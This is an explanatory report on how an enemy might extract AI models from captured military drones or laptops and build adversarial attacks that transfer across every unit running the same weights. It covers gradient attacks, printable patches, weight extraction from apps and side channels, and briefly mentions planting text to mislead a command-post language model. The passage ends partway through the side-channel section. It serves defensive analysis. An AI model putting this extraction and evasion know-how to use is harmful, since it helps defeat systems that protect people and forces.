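# Captured military edge AI models and adversarial attacks on every unit that runs them

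## What a captured model is and why one loss could affect every unit

An edge model is an AI model that runs on a computer inside a fielded device, such as a drone, a vehicle or a command-post laptop, without a link to a data centre. Armies want them because radio links fail under jamming, and a drone that recognises its target on board can finish an attack after the pilot loses the video feed. But some of these devices are lost in enemy-held territory with the model on board. An enemy who recovers one may be able to copy the model, study it at leisure and design camouflage, decoys or text that make it fail. If hundreds of other units run the same model, the same attacks may work against them too.

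### What the device holds

Most vision and language models today are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic that turn an input (a photograph, a sentence) into an output (a box around a tank, the next word). The architecture is the layout of the chain, and the weights are the numbers inside it, often millions or billions of them. To train the network, engineers feed it many examples, and a program adjusts the weights until the outputs are right. Together, the architecture and weights determine how the model responds to any input. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) treats the pair as a computer program. This is a good way to think about capture, because whoever copies the file has the whole model, and the copy behaves as the original does.

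Training an AI model takes large computers, but running the finished model takes much less computing power. Ukrainian investigators have linked the Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer whose cheapest variants cost $249, to four families of Russian weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The same outlet explained in *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims* that such a module could recognise images on board a cruise missile and pass the result to a separate guidance system.

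A downed drone may carry two vision models. A detector searches each camera frame for the kinds of object it learned in training and draws a labelled box around each one. A tracker follows one object that the operator or the detector has already picked. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) describes how current trackers work. The model keeps a first picture of the target as a template and proposes several boxes in every later frame, each with a position, size and confidence score. The drone follows the box with the highest score. The drone may also carry terrain images for navigation without GPS and code that lists the classes of target, neither of which is a model. Ukrainian investigators found both in Russian modules, including those from a drone that crashed in Zaporizhzhia.

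An enemy that overruns a command post could capture a language model. *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025), a paper by the model's vendor, presents a military language model for computers with no network connection, and the developers are studying versions as small as half a billion parameters (roughly, weights). Centurion III, a laptop-class system from the company Legion Intelligence, switches to a local model when the connection drops. Military Embedded Systems' *Legion Intelligence unveils agentic AI platform and laptop-class edge system* (2026) reports the company's claim that the system has supported the intelligence staff of a US Army corps in an exercise.

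The local models that Centurion III supports, including Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the weights. An enemy who seizes a laptop running one of these models learns which model the staff use, and perhaps their instructions and documents, but gains no weights that were secret before. A version retrained on military data could be more valuable to capture. EdgeRunner AI's *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army Artificial Intelligence Integration Center Collaborate* announces one such model, tailored to Army users. The company calls this model open-weight too, but does not specify in the announcement who may download it.

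### Why many units run the same weights

When a maker trains a model once and copies the file to every unit, all the units run identical weights, whether or not anyone decided they should.

The alternative is model diversity, which means giving different units models that fail on different inputs. This is expensive because, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues point out, each independently trained model requires another training run. Training a set of models jointly to give them different weaknesses is more expensive still, because the computation grows with the square of the number of models. Of the two experiments they cite, one produced two models and the other produced six. Data is also a constraint. A force could split its training images and build a separate model from each part, but *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Zhang, Hartnett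 and colleagues from the US research organisation RAND, found that this produces weaker models, which are easier to fool.

Approval testing also gives makers a reason to use the same weights in every drone. Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* reports that the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence and Brave1, a defence innovation cluster, put drones from seven companies through the same test. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Two hits in three attempts counted as a pass. Six of the seven makers passed, and the testers recommended them for procurement. That recommendation was presumably based on the version tested, so a maker who wanted to ship fifty different sets of weights would have to show that the other forty-nine perform as well,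 or persuade the ministry to assume they do.

One product then goes to many buyers. AURA AI is a guidance module that DOD Solution, an Estonian-Ukrainian company, builds around its own single-board computer. The Ukrainian maker TAF Industries now fits it to the Kolibri 10 Advance, a small attack drone that a pilot flies through a live camera view. According to LB.ua's *TAF Industries і DOD Solution інтегрували ШІ-модуль у FPV-дрон Колібрі 10 Advance* (2026), the module detects, recognises and tracks fixed and moving targets, distinguishes classes of vehicle and, once the operator confirms the attack, guides the drone to the target even if the radio link fails. UA.News' *Ukrainian Kolibri FPV drones have been equipped with an artificial intelligence module* reports that units of the 93rd Mechanised Brigade and the 3rd Assault Brigade have flown it in combat testing. Any military unit can now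 order the drone on Brave1 Market, an online marketplace for the armed forces. TAF chose this airframe because the company produces more of them than any other. The module can also be fitted to other platforms, which usually takes one to two weeks, the company told РБК-Україна's *Українські FPV-дрони отримали штучний інтелект AURA AI*.

None of the three outlets reports whether all copies of AURA AI carry the same weights. DOD Solution may ship different versions to different customers or update them often. For the reasons above, it seems more likely that every customer gets the same file, but this is a guess.

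An army uses more than one model. Ukrainian units already use more than 70 different systems with AI or computer vision to strike targets, according to Censor.NET. "Every unit" therefore means every unit running the same version of the same product. That could be a few crews for a niche product or a large part of the fleet for a popular module.

### What the enemy gains from the weights

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the target model's full architecture and weights. The attacker can use these to calculate which change to each pixel would push the output furthest towards an error, make the changes, and repeat. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the weights and works from the model's outputs or from a surrogate model, which the attacker holds and uses in place of the target. Attacks built on one model often work on another, and the share that do is called the transfer rate.

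Most real attackers fall between these two extremes. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls the cases in between "gray-box", and one of its examples is an attacker who has the model and its parameters but not the training data. Strictly, someone with a captured drone is in this position. The missing data should matter little against the captured model itself, since the attacker can take their own photographs and compute the rest from the weights. NIST's more specific description of white-box evasion requires only the architecture and parameters.

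The captured copy is identical to the model on every unit that runs the same weights, so an attack developed on it is a white-box attack against all of those units at once. If a unit runs different weights, the copy is only a surrogate, and the enemy depends on the attack transferring well.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues state without qualification that if all users have identical copies of a model, an attack that works on one copy will always work on the others. This is true when every copy receives exactly the same input, such as the same image file. Two drones will hardly ever photograph a truck from the same angle in the same light, so a painted truck that fools the model on one drone is not certain to fool the copy on another.

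Capturing a model can make attacks on it more effective, but an uncaptured model can also be vulnerable. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues tested both cases on a small image classifier that labelled 73 percent of clean test pictures correctly. A white-box attack, which uses perfect knowledge of the model, cut its accuracy to 8 percent. An attacker who had neither the training data nor the right architecture, and so built a surrogate from scratch, still cut accuracy to 18 percent. The researchers warn that results will vary from case to case, and a detector on a moving drone is a much harder target than a classifier of small pictures.

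### Three things an attack can aim at

An attacker's simplest aim is to hide a real target, such as a truck, from the detector. Another is to create a decoy that the detector marks as a real target, such as a rocket launcher. Decoys can waste munitions, and where people check each detection, they also take up the checkers' time. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues studied hiding targets and left decoys to later work, so their finding that the risk is smaller than academic research implies does not extend to decoys.

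An attacker can also misdirect the tracker without interfering with detection. Xie and colleagues printed a pattern on an umbrella that makes a tracker draw too small a box around the person carrying it. The drones this targets steer to keep the box a constant size, so when it shrinks, they fly closer as if the person were walking away, until somebody can catch them with a net gun or they crash. A strike drone does not keep its distance, so this trick would be of little use against one. The natural military version would pull the aim point off the target. That is closer to the older attacks that Xie and colleagues cite, which make a tracker lose its object.

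The equivalent attack on a language model in a command post is a passage of text that leads to a wrong summary or a missed warning. The attacker plants it where the staff will feed it to the model. An attacker cannot change a word by a fraction, as they can a pixel's value, and the altered text has to keep its original meaning. NIST counts these constraints among the main difficulties of attacking text models.

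### Adversarial examples and plain disguises

An adversarial example is an input that someone has optimised to make a model get it wrong. An adversarial patch is an adversarial example in the form of a pattern that can be printed or painted to fool a vision model in the physical world. An out-of-distribution disguise is a cruder method, in which someone chooses an appearance unlike the training images without optimising it against any model. Battlefield reports often confuse patches with these disguises, and a photograph rarely shows which was used, because stripes on a truck could come from weeks of computation on a stolen model or from a driver's guess about what might work.

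Attackers outside the laboratory often seem to work from hunches. NIST recounts a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages, in which researchers picked out 100 evasive samples among 4,600 that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without optimising anything. NIST still calls these samples adversarial examples, a confusion that also appears in war reporting. A model can also fail when nobody is trying to fool it. In the RAND group's outdoor trial, one detector often mistook an unmodified Jeep for a building. None of the detectors had a class for Jeeps, and two of the three were not built for desert scenes.

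The distinction matters because a disguise requires no captured device. If stripes that nobody optimised defeat a drone, that is not evidence about the danger of losing a model. The remedies also differ. A new model trained on the same photographs might do just as badly with a striped truck, but adding pictures of striped trucks to the training set would probably help.

### Five conditions

One lost device can endanger every unit that shares its model only if all of the following conditions hold. If any of them fails, the enemy can still fall back on a surrogate model or a disguise.

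1. The enemy recovers the device in a usable state. Battlefield reports bear on this, and the Russian modules in Ukrainian hands show that it happens.

2. The model is readable. Here the evidence comes from bench experiments, and to a lesser extent from recovered weapons. The Russian modules had no encryption, but what Tom's Hardware describes investigators examining is imagery and code, which falls short of a working copy of the weights. Makers can also hide the weights in a protected part of the processor or build them into the chip, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues note. Even then, an enemy who can switch the device on may be able to show it images and record its answers. NIST puts the number of queries that recent black-box methods need at typically under 1,000.

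3. The enemy can design an input that defeats the model. Theory and computer experiments bear on this condition, and they are also where most of the research lies.

4. Somebody can make that input and use it outdoors, on a real vehicle, at the distances and angles from which drones look. Only outdoor trials can test this. The RAND group's patches cut detection to nearly zero on the computer and proved much harder to make work on the Jeep.

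5. The force still runs that model when the countermeasure arrives. This is a race between the exploitation time, from the capture of a device to a countermeasure in use in the field, and the time the force takes to replace the model. Replacing it on a schedule or after a known loss is called rotation. The evidence consists largely of analysts' assessments and battlefield reports. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues reckon that a software update takes hours and retraining personnel takes weeks, but that the time to notice an attack is highly variable. Their proposal to keep spare models on the shelf also presupposes credible knowledge that somebody has stolen the current one, and a crew whose drone fails to return may not know whether it burned or landed intact in a field.

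## Theory: why an input built for one copy fools the others

An enemy that recovers a drone and copies the model off it can compute an attack using the basic methods that researchers published between 2014 and 2017. Their papers also explain why a pattern computed on one copy should work on the rest, and why it will sometimes fail.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

Engineers train a model by means of a loss, a number that is close to zero when the output is right and grows as the output gets worse. Training holds the pictures fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker does the reverse, holding the weights fixed and adjusting the picture to raise it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's problem as:

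maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S

Here L is the loss, θ the weights, x the original picture, y its correct label and δ the change to the picture. S is the set of changes the attacker may make. Researchers often let every pixel change by at most a small amount ε, so that a person would hardly notice. A crew painting a truck can instead use bold colours, but only on the truck. An attacker who wants a decoy instead of a disguise picks the label the model should output and searches for the change that makes that label most likely.

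Nobody can try every possible change to a picture with a million pixels, but the gradient makes this unnecessary. It gives, for each pixel, how steeply the loss rises or falls as that pixel gets slightly brighter. Anyone with the weights can compute it exactly, using the same routine that engineers use in training. Without the weights, it has to be estimated from the model's outputs or replaced with the gradient of a surrogate model.

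A classifier with two pixels is small enough to attack by hand. Let the brightness of each pixel run from 0 to 1, and let the classifier compute

score = 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.5

and output "truck" whenever the score is above zero. A picture with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4 scores 1.5 − 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.2, so the output is "truck". The attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.1. Brightening the first pixel raises the score and brightening the second lowers it, so the most damaging change is to darken the first and brighten the second. The new picture (0.4, 0.5) scores 1.2 − 1.0 − 0.5 = −0.3, and the classifier no longer outputs "truck". The other three ways of moving both pixels by 0.1 give scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, all still "truck". Mud splashed at random on a vehicle is therefore much less dangerous to the model than a calculated change of the same size.

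More pixels make the attacker's job easier. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out that the shift in the score equals ε times the average size of the weights times the number of pixels. In the example, that is 0.1 × 2.5 × 2 = 0.5. With fifty pixels and weights of the same average size, an ε of 0.004, about one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image, produces the same shift. Real networks do not have such convenient weights, but many changes too small to notice can still add up to a large change in the output.

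The two-pixel attack is an instance of their fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of L at x)

For a linear classifier like the one above, this single step is the best possible attack. Goodfellow and his co-authors tried it on one that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and the error rate rose from 1.6 percent to 99 percent. Their ε of 0.25 was large, but a person could still read the digits.

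In a deep network the gradient changes as the picture changes, so one big step can miss. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. If a step leaves the permitted set S, the method moves the picture back to the nearest point inside. Mądry and colleagues ran this search from 100,000 random starting points on each of several test pictures, and the final losses were nearly the same every time. They conjecture that no attack based on gradients alone will do much better. If they are right, an enemy with the weights needs no special skill, because the standard method already gets close to the worst that such an attack can do. But their evidence comes from small pictures of digits and everyday objects, and a detector on a drone could behave differently.

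### From one picture to a reusable pattern

An attack that works on only one picture is of little military use. The attacker cannot edit the frames in a drone's memory, and a truck appears in thousands of frames, no two alike. So the pattern has to work across pictures the attacker has never seen.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that one fixed change can alter a model's label for most pictures. The change must stay below a size limit and alter the label of a random picture with at least a target probability. Their program works through a set of pictures. When the current change fails on one, the program finds the smallest extra push that would alter that picture's label, adds it, and trims the total back to the size limit. It repeats this until enough labels change.

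They built such changes from 10,000 pictures and tested them on 50,000 others. Across six networks, the changes altered the labels of 78 to 94 percent of the new pictures, although no pixel value changed by more than 10 on a scale of 255. For one network, a change built from only 500 pictures altered more than 30 percent of labels. The 10,000 pictures came from the networks' training set, which a captured drone would not normally contain, but the result with 500 pictures suggests that an enemy's own photographs might be enough.

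These changes cover the whole frame, sky included, and paint does not. They also don't tolerate changes of view particularly well. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, found in preliminary tests that universal perturbations are no more inherently robust to rotation and similar changes than ordinary ones. Their own method, Expectation over Transformation, deals with this directly. The attacker chooses a range of viewing conditions, such as angle, distance, lighting and camera noise, and searches for the surface pattern x′ that does best on average:

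maximise the average, over conditions c, of log P(wanted label | c(x′))

Here c(x′) is the picture a camera would take of the pattern under condition c, and P is the probability the model assigns to the label the attacker wants. A further term penalises visible differences from the original object. At each step the program renders the object under a batch of random conditions, computes the gradient for each and adjusts the pattern along the average gradient.

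Athalye and his co-authors printed a plastic turtle with a pattern meant to make a classifier output "rifle", and photographed it 100 times while walking around it. The classifier output "rifle" in 82 photographs, another wrong label in 16 and "turtle" in 2. It labelled a baseball meant to be classified as "espresso" as intended in 59 photographs and correctly in 10.

The method guarantees nothing outside the chosen range of conditions, and a wider range requires a more visible pattern. For the turtle, the simulated camera distance varied by a factor of only 1.2. If a drone locks on at 500 metres and closes to 50 metres, the distance changes by a factor of ten, and at 500 metres most of the pattern's detail may be smaller than a pixel. So the turtle shows that a pattern can survive a change of angle, but it is weak evidence that one would keep fooling a drone as it approaches.

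### Same weights, different views

Copies with identical weights give the same output for the same frame, apart from tiny rounding differences if their chips differ. But two drones rarely see the same frame, because their lenses, sensor noise, direction of approach, height and lighting differ. The success rate against a fleet of identical models is therefore the share of real views in which the pattern works. Expectation over Transformation is designed to raise that share, and the turtle's 82 percent is an estimate of it for one object and one photographer.

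A pattern that defeats the model from the front left at noon will also defeat every copy that approaches from that side at that hour. An enemy with the captured model can work out which views are safe and park accordingly.

### Why attacks partly transfer to other models

In practice, many attacks built for one model also work on others, even when the models have different architectures and were trained on separate data. If two models had nothing in common, an attack on one would work no better than noise against the other.

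Goodfellow and colleagues gave the earliest explanation covered here. They argued that an attack only needs to push the picture in roughly the right direction, and that networks trained for the same task resemble the same simple linear classifier, so many of the directions that fool one also fool the others. In one test, they built attacks on a deep network and tried them on a linear model. When both models mislabeled a picture, they gave it the same wrong label 84.6 percent of the time.

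The explanation assumes that a network behaves almost linearly near a given picture. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found it false, because the path from a picture to its adversarial version crosses many separate linear pieces, significantly more than a path in a random direction. This undermines the claim that near-linearity causes adversarial examples. It does not refute the claim that changes in the same directions fool different models, which is the claim that matters for a captured copy.

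A later explanation is that the weakness comes from the training data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any number computed from a picture. With the correct label y written as +1 or −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, which means that on average it points to the right label. It is robust if that average stays positive even when each picture is changed in the worst permitted way. Many features are useful but not robust. For example, a faint texture might appear with tracked vehicles in thousands of photographs, so the model learns to use it, but a slight change of shade could make it point to the wrong label.

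To test this, researchers took a set of small pictures in ten classes, altered each one slightly so that a standard model assigned it a wrong class, and relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new labels look wrong, since a picture that plainly shows a dog may be labelled "cat". A fresh model trained on this set still got 63.3 percent of ordinary pictures right, against 95.3 percent for a model with normal training and about 10 percent for guessing. The alterations must therefore have carried real information about the classes in the new labels. The researchers also used a single network to build a set of this kind and trained five architectures on it. That network's attacks transferred most often to the architectures that learned most from the set.

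This explanation is probably incomplete, as Ilyas and colleagues note. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer and from which a new model learns nothing, so some attacks exploit quirks of a single model. Others have questioned whether the features should be called features. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether they are real aspects of the world or artefacts. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disagrees with the label but accepts that the account explains transfer well. The status of the features is secondary for a force deciding how many models to field, because if they come from the photographs, ten models trained on the same photographs can all learn the same fragile cues.

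A second two-pixel classifier, with score = 3x₁ + 2x₂ − 2.1, also gives the original picture a score of 0.2 and outputs "truck". The attack built on the first classifier, (0.4, 0.5), lowers this second score only to 0.1, so the output is still "truck". An attack built for the second classifier would darken both pixels and lower the score by 0.5. The first attack lowers it by only a fifth as much because the two classifiers' weights have the same sign for the first pixel but opposite signs for the second.

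Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, turned this into a general rule. They limit the overall length of the change instead of each pixel separately, and they assume that the change is small enough, or the model smooth enough, for the loss to behave linearly. The attacker then moves a distance ε along the surrogate's gradient, which I'll write as g′, and the target's loss rises by

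ε · (g′ · g) / |g′|

where g is the target's own gradient. With the target's weights in hand, the attacker could have raised the loss by ε · |g|. The ratio of the two is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. It equals 1 when the surrogate is the target and 0 when the gradients are at right angles. For the two classifiers above it is 5/13, or about 0.38.

An attack succeeds if it raises the loss far enough to change the output, so a weakly aligned attack can still work if the perturbation is large enough. A cosine of 0.38 therefore does not mean that 38 percent of attacks transfer. Demontis et al. note that attacks designed for maximum confidence transfer better than those that barely cross the decision boundary. This may partly explain why measured transfer rates, covered in a later section, vary so widely.

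Demontis and colleagues also found that simpler models with smoother losses tend to be better surrogates than complex ones. An enemy attacking units that run a different version might therefore do better with a simple model of its own than with the captured one. Their experiments covered handwritten digits, Android malware and faces, so it is unclear whether this holds for drone detectors.

### The share of the force that fails

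Let s be the share of units that run the captured version, w the attack's success rate on those units, and t its success rate on units with other versions. In a force of N units, sN run the captured version, and on average w · sN of them fail. The remaining (1 − s)N units add t · (1 − s)N failures. Dividing by N gives the expected share of the force that the attack fools:

F = w·s + t·(1 − s)

The table uses illustrative numbers, with w = 0.9 throughout and the force split equally between versions.

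| Number of versions | F if t = 0.1 | F if t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.54 |

The formula is equivalent to F = t + s·(w − t). Adding versions shrinks s but does not change t, so F never falls below t, however many versions the force fields. The first few versions bring most of the benefit. Going from one version to five removes 80 percent of the gap between w and t, and going from five to ten removes only another 10 percent. If t is 0.5, a force would probably gain more from making its models fail on different inputs than from adding more versions.

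Both values of t are plausible. Universal changes that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built for one network altered between 39 and 74 percent of labels on other networks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report 6.5 percent for one attack on separately trained copies of a road-sign classifier.

Assuming equal shares favors the defender, because the most used version is also the one the enemy is most likely to recover. Suppose one version runs on 80 percent of units and four others on 5 percent each, and every unit is equally likely to be lost. The expected value of s is the sum of the squared shares, 0.65, and with t = 0.1 the expected F is 0.62. This force has five versions, but its expected F is closer to that of a force with one or two equally common versions.

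F is an average, so it doesn't measure whether drones fail together. Suppose six drones attack one painted vehicle. If they all run the captured version and the pattern defeats either all of them or none, the chance that all six fail is 0.9. If each fails independently with a chance of 0.26, as in the five-version force, the chance that all six fail is 0.26⁶, or about 0.0003. Both figures are idealised bounds, and the chance in a real attack would fall between them.

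The comparison also changes both the failure rate and the correlation between failures at once. If six drones run the captured version but their views differ enough to make their failures independent, the chance that all six fail is 0.9⁶, or 0.53. That chance also depends on how the force distributes its versions. If the six drones come from one batch and share a version, there is a one-in-five chance that it is the captured one, and the chance that all six fail is about 0.11. If each drone instead gets one of the five versions at random, the chance drops to 0.0003, although the average number of failures is the same. That figure is probably too low, because a pattern that exploits features common to the training photographs will tend to defeat several of the other versions together.

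### What the capture adds

An enemy who has captured nothing can still build an attack on a public model and hope that it transfers. Capture therefore raises the success rate by w − p, where p is the success rate of that attack against the same fielded version. If w is 0.9 and p is 0.6, capture adds 0.3. If p is 0.85, it adds only 0.05.

The RAND classifier from the previous section gives a rough estimate of how much knowing the model helps an attacker. Attacks built with the model itself lowered accuracy by ten percentage points more than attacks built with a home-made surrogate. Mądry and colleagues trained a classifier to resist attack, and it kept 46 percent accuracy against their strongest white-box attack and more than 64 percent against transfer attacks, a gap of about 18 points. Both results come from small images, so they are weak evidence about paint on a vehicle.

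Capturing a staff laptop's unmodified open-weight language model gives an attacker no advantage over using the public surrogate, because the two are the same model. The advantage from capturing a drone detector that a maker has adapted from a public one is presumably somewhere between zero and the advantage from capturing a model trained from scratch.

The value of p also limits what model diversity can achieve. An enemy will use whichever attack works best. If an attack built on a public model succeeds 40 percent of the time against every version, a force with ten versions should expect to lose 0.40 rather than the 0.18 in the table.

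Capture also lets the enemy test a pattern on the real model before painting anything, a benefit that success rates don't measure. An attacker with only a surrogate doesn't learn whether the pattern works until the drone arrives.

### How far the software monoculture argument carries over

The security specialists Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues made a similar argument about ordinary software in *CyberInsecurity* (2003). They warned about the dominance of Microsoft Windows, which made up 94 percent of consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. They called this a monoculture, a word Geer traces in *monoculture on the back of the envelope* to a 1997 talk, probably by the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest.

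They argue from the fact that an attack exploits a flaw already in the software. When nearly all computers have the same flaw, a malicious program that has taken over one machine can spread to the next with little guesswork, in what they call a cascade failure. Spare machines protect against random faults, but not against an attack that can reach them too. The remedy is to run more than one kind of system.

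The point about spare machines applies to drones almost unchanged. Sending six drones instead of one protects against a faulty motor but gives little protection against a pattern that defeats all six. Drones are more exposed than computers in one respect, because an administrator can disconnect a computer from the network, but a drone has to point its sensors at its target, where the enemy puts the pattern.

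Paint that fools the model can't cause the cascade that a computer worm does, because it doesn't copy itself. The enemy has to paint every vehicle it wants to protect, and a drone that misses a painted truck doesn't infect other drones. The damage therefore grows only as fast as the enemy can paint vehicles.

Diversity also protects AI models less than it protects operating systems. Geer and colleagues could reasonably expect an attack on one operating system to fail on another, so in the formula t would be close to zero and F would be about w divided by the number of versions. But models trained on similar photographs share weaknesses even when engineers copied nothing between them, so t can be well above zero.

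A model's weakness is also harder to repair than a software flaw because it is spread across the model's weights, whereas a programmer can often fix software by changing the faulty code. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained one network on pictures that contained their universal changes. A newly computed change still altered 76.2 percent of the network's labels, down from 93.7 percent before retraining.

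According to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006), Microsoft responded to the monoculture problem by announcing that it would scramble code in Windows Vista to make it more resistant to viruses and worms. Scrambling can help because many software attacks depend on how a program is arranged inside the machine, and the program can do the same job in a different arrangement. The equivalent for a neural network would be to shuffle its internal units while keeping all their connections. This would change the file but not the model's output or gradients for any input, so the old attack would work exactly as before. To stop an attack from carrying over, the copies have to respond differently to the attacker's inputs while still agreeing on ordinary ones.

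## Getting a model out of a device: bench experiments and consumer products

An enemy who recovers a drone will presumably try the easiest method first, copying the model from the device's storage. If the maker encrypted the file, the enemy can let the device decrypt it and copy the result from memory. An enemy who can do neither may still be able to work out the weights from the faint electromagnetic signals the chip gives off as it calculates. Researchers have tried all three methods, the first two mainly on phone apps and the third on small computers of the kind drones carry.

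### Copying the file

Phone apps are a useful comparison because they also put the model in strangers' hands. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) covered 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores, of which 1,468 ran a model on the phone. Of these, 602 (41 percent) left the model files unencrypted, so anyone who downloaded and unpacked the app had the model. Only 26 percent of the apps with models on Google Play encrypted them, compared with 66 percent in the Chinese store 360 Mobile Assistant.

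The researchers counted only encryption as protection. Some makers strip the readable names out of a model file or invent their own file format. This slows down someone who wants to understand the model, but that person can often still run it.

To test how well encryption protected the models, the researchers picked 82 apps that seemed to use it, ran them on their own phones and tried to copy each model from memory after the app had decrypted it. Many apps never loaded a model because the feature required a local phone number or bank account. Of the 29 apps that did load a model, the researchers recovered it from 18, which is 62 percent, although the paper gives 66. They allowed about two hours per app and used deliberately simple tools, so a determined attacker could probably recover more. But they also favoured apps whose models looked easy to extract, which raises the figure.

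Extra encryption did not stop Sun and colleagues from recovering models. The maker of one loan app had encrypted each model, packed the models together and encrypted the package again. Another maker had encrypted the program code as well as the models. Both defenses failed because an app has to undo every layer of encryption before it can use the model.

The study also found a civilian version of the fleet problem. A single model for "liveness detection", which checks that the camera is looking at a living person and not a photograph, was used in 81 apps. The 18 models the researchers extracted were used in 347 apps. Vendors such as the Chinese company SenseTime sell the same model to many app makers, just as a maker of drone guidance modules may sell one module for several airframes. An attacker needs only one copy, and can take it from whichever product is easiest to obtain. Sun and colleagues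 warn that a leak from any one of the 81 apps would make the liveness check easier to bypass in all of them, though they did not try to fool the model themselves.

They told 12 major vendors about the leaks, and five replied. One vendor had not known that its models could leak. Two others said they had no practical way to protect their models, and one of the two was waiting for hardware that could.

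These figures are about six years old, and app makers may have become more careful since. The figures also may not apply to drone makers. A military customer can demand protection that an app store does not, but a small company that has to ship thousands of cheap drones quickly may skip it. The unencrypted modules that Ukrainian investigators found in Russian weapons suggest that some companies do.

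### From a copied file to a working attack

A copied model file is not always ready to use in an attack. Many phone models are stored in TensorFlow Lite, a Google format designed for running models on small devices rather than training them, so standard attack tools cannot compute the gradients they need from it. *Smart App Attack* (Huang and Chen, 2022) therefore calls its attacker "grey-box", meaning one who can read every weight but cannot run a white-box attack directly. Drone makers probably also ship their models in formats meant only for running them, so an enemy might face the same obstacle.

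Huang and Chen got around this by exploiting how most app makers build models. Because training from scratch is expensive, a maker fine-tunes a public model, often leaving the early layers unchanged and retraining the rest on the maker's own pictures. Huang and Chen compared the extracted file with public models to identify the one it came from and see which layers the maker had changed. They then built a trainable model related to the extracted one and used it as a surrogate.

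Laboratory tests compared this with attacks built on the public parent model alone. Each figure is the percentage of 50 pictures, all of one class, that fooled the target model.

| Task and public parent | Attack built on the parent alone | Attack built on the relative |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers, MobileNetV2 | 14 | 44 |
| Flowers, InceptionV3 | 4 | 22 |
| Flowers, ResNet50V2 | 6 | 20 |
| Everyday objects, MobileNetV2 | 6 | 24 |
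| Traffic signs, MobileNetV2 | 34 | 78 |

The middle column is roughly p from the previous section, the success rate of an enemy who has captured no device but guesses the right public model. Having the model file multiplied that rate by two to six. Retraining more of the parent did not protect the flower model. When the researchers retrained its top 60 layers as well as its final one, their attack succeeded on 62 percent of pictures, up from 48 percent.

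Most of these rates are still far below the near-100 percent that Huang and Chen say white-box attacks often achieve, so the format did hinder the attacker. But Huang and Chen wanted a method that would work on any app, and they rejected converting each model by hand because it would not scale. An intelligence service interested in one widely used drone would not have that problem. Their attacks also had to be almost invisible to people, a constraint that does not apply to paint on a truck.

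Huang and Chen then searched 63,112 Google Play apps, found 53 with fine-tuned models, and fooled 38 of those 53, or 71.7 percent. They count an app as fooled if their altered pictures deceived it without a person noticing the change, so the 71.7 percent doesn't measure how many pictures worked on each app. Some attempts failed because the app had no list of the classes its model could output, and others because the researchers could not find enough pictures of rare subjects such as prostate cancer. An enemy attacking a drone's detector would hardly be short of pictures, since the ones it needs are of its own vehicles.

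In an earlier study by the same group, *Robustness of on-device Models*, Huang, Hu and Chen (2021) tested eleven attack methods on ten apps with fine-tuned models, using ten pictures for each app. They used the extracted model file only to identify its parent model, then built the attacks on the parent. These attacks fooled every app at least once and succeeded on 23 percent of pictures on average, compared with 7 percent for attacks built on a randomly chosen public model.

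Even the 7 percent may be too high. On an app that recognises Pokémon, all eleven attack methods, when built on a random model, fooled the app on exactly two pictures out of ten. The app probably got those two pictures wrong without any attack, but the paper does not report a test on unaltered pictures to check this.

The closer an app's model was to its parent, the more often the attacks worked. A skin-cancer model that shared 98 percent of its parameters with its parent failed on 57 percent of pictures, while a model for spotting spoiled fruit, which shared 30 percent, failed on 4 percent. The correlation across the ten models was 0.93, but two models nearly identical to their parent account for much of it.

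A drone maker that starts from a public detector therefore has reason to hide which one it used. This is hard, because only a limited number of popular detectors run well on a small computer, and an enemy could try them all.

### Measuring a working chip

An enemy who cannot read the model file in storage or in memory may use a side channel, a physical trace of a computation such as its timing, power use or electromagnetic signal. Researchers began using side channels in the 1990s to recover secret keys from smartcards, and later applied them to neural networks.

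The method depends on the fact that a chip cannot calculate a long weighted sum in one go. It keeps a running total and adds to it step by step:

s_j = s_(j−1) + w_j · x_j

Here x_j is an input, w_j a weight and s_j the running total after step j. The electromagnetic signal varies slightly with the total. An attacker who knows the inputs and has already worked out the earlier weights can calculate the total for each possible value of the next weight. The attacker then checks which value best matches the recorded signals. This takes hundreds of thousands or millions of recordings, because a single one is far too noisy.

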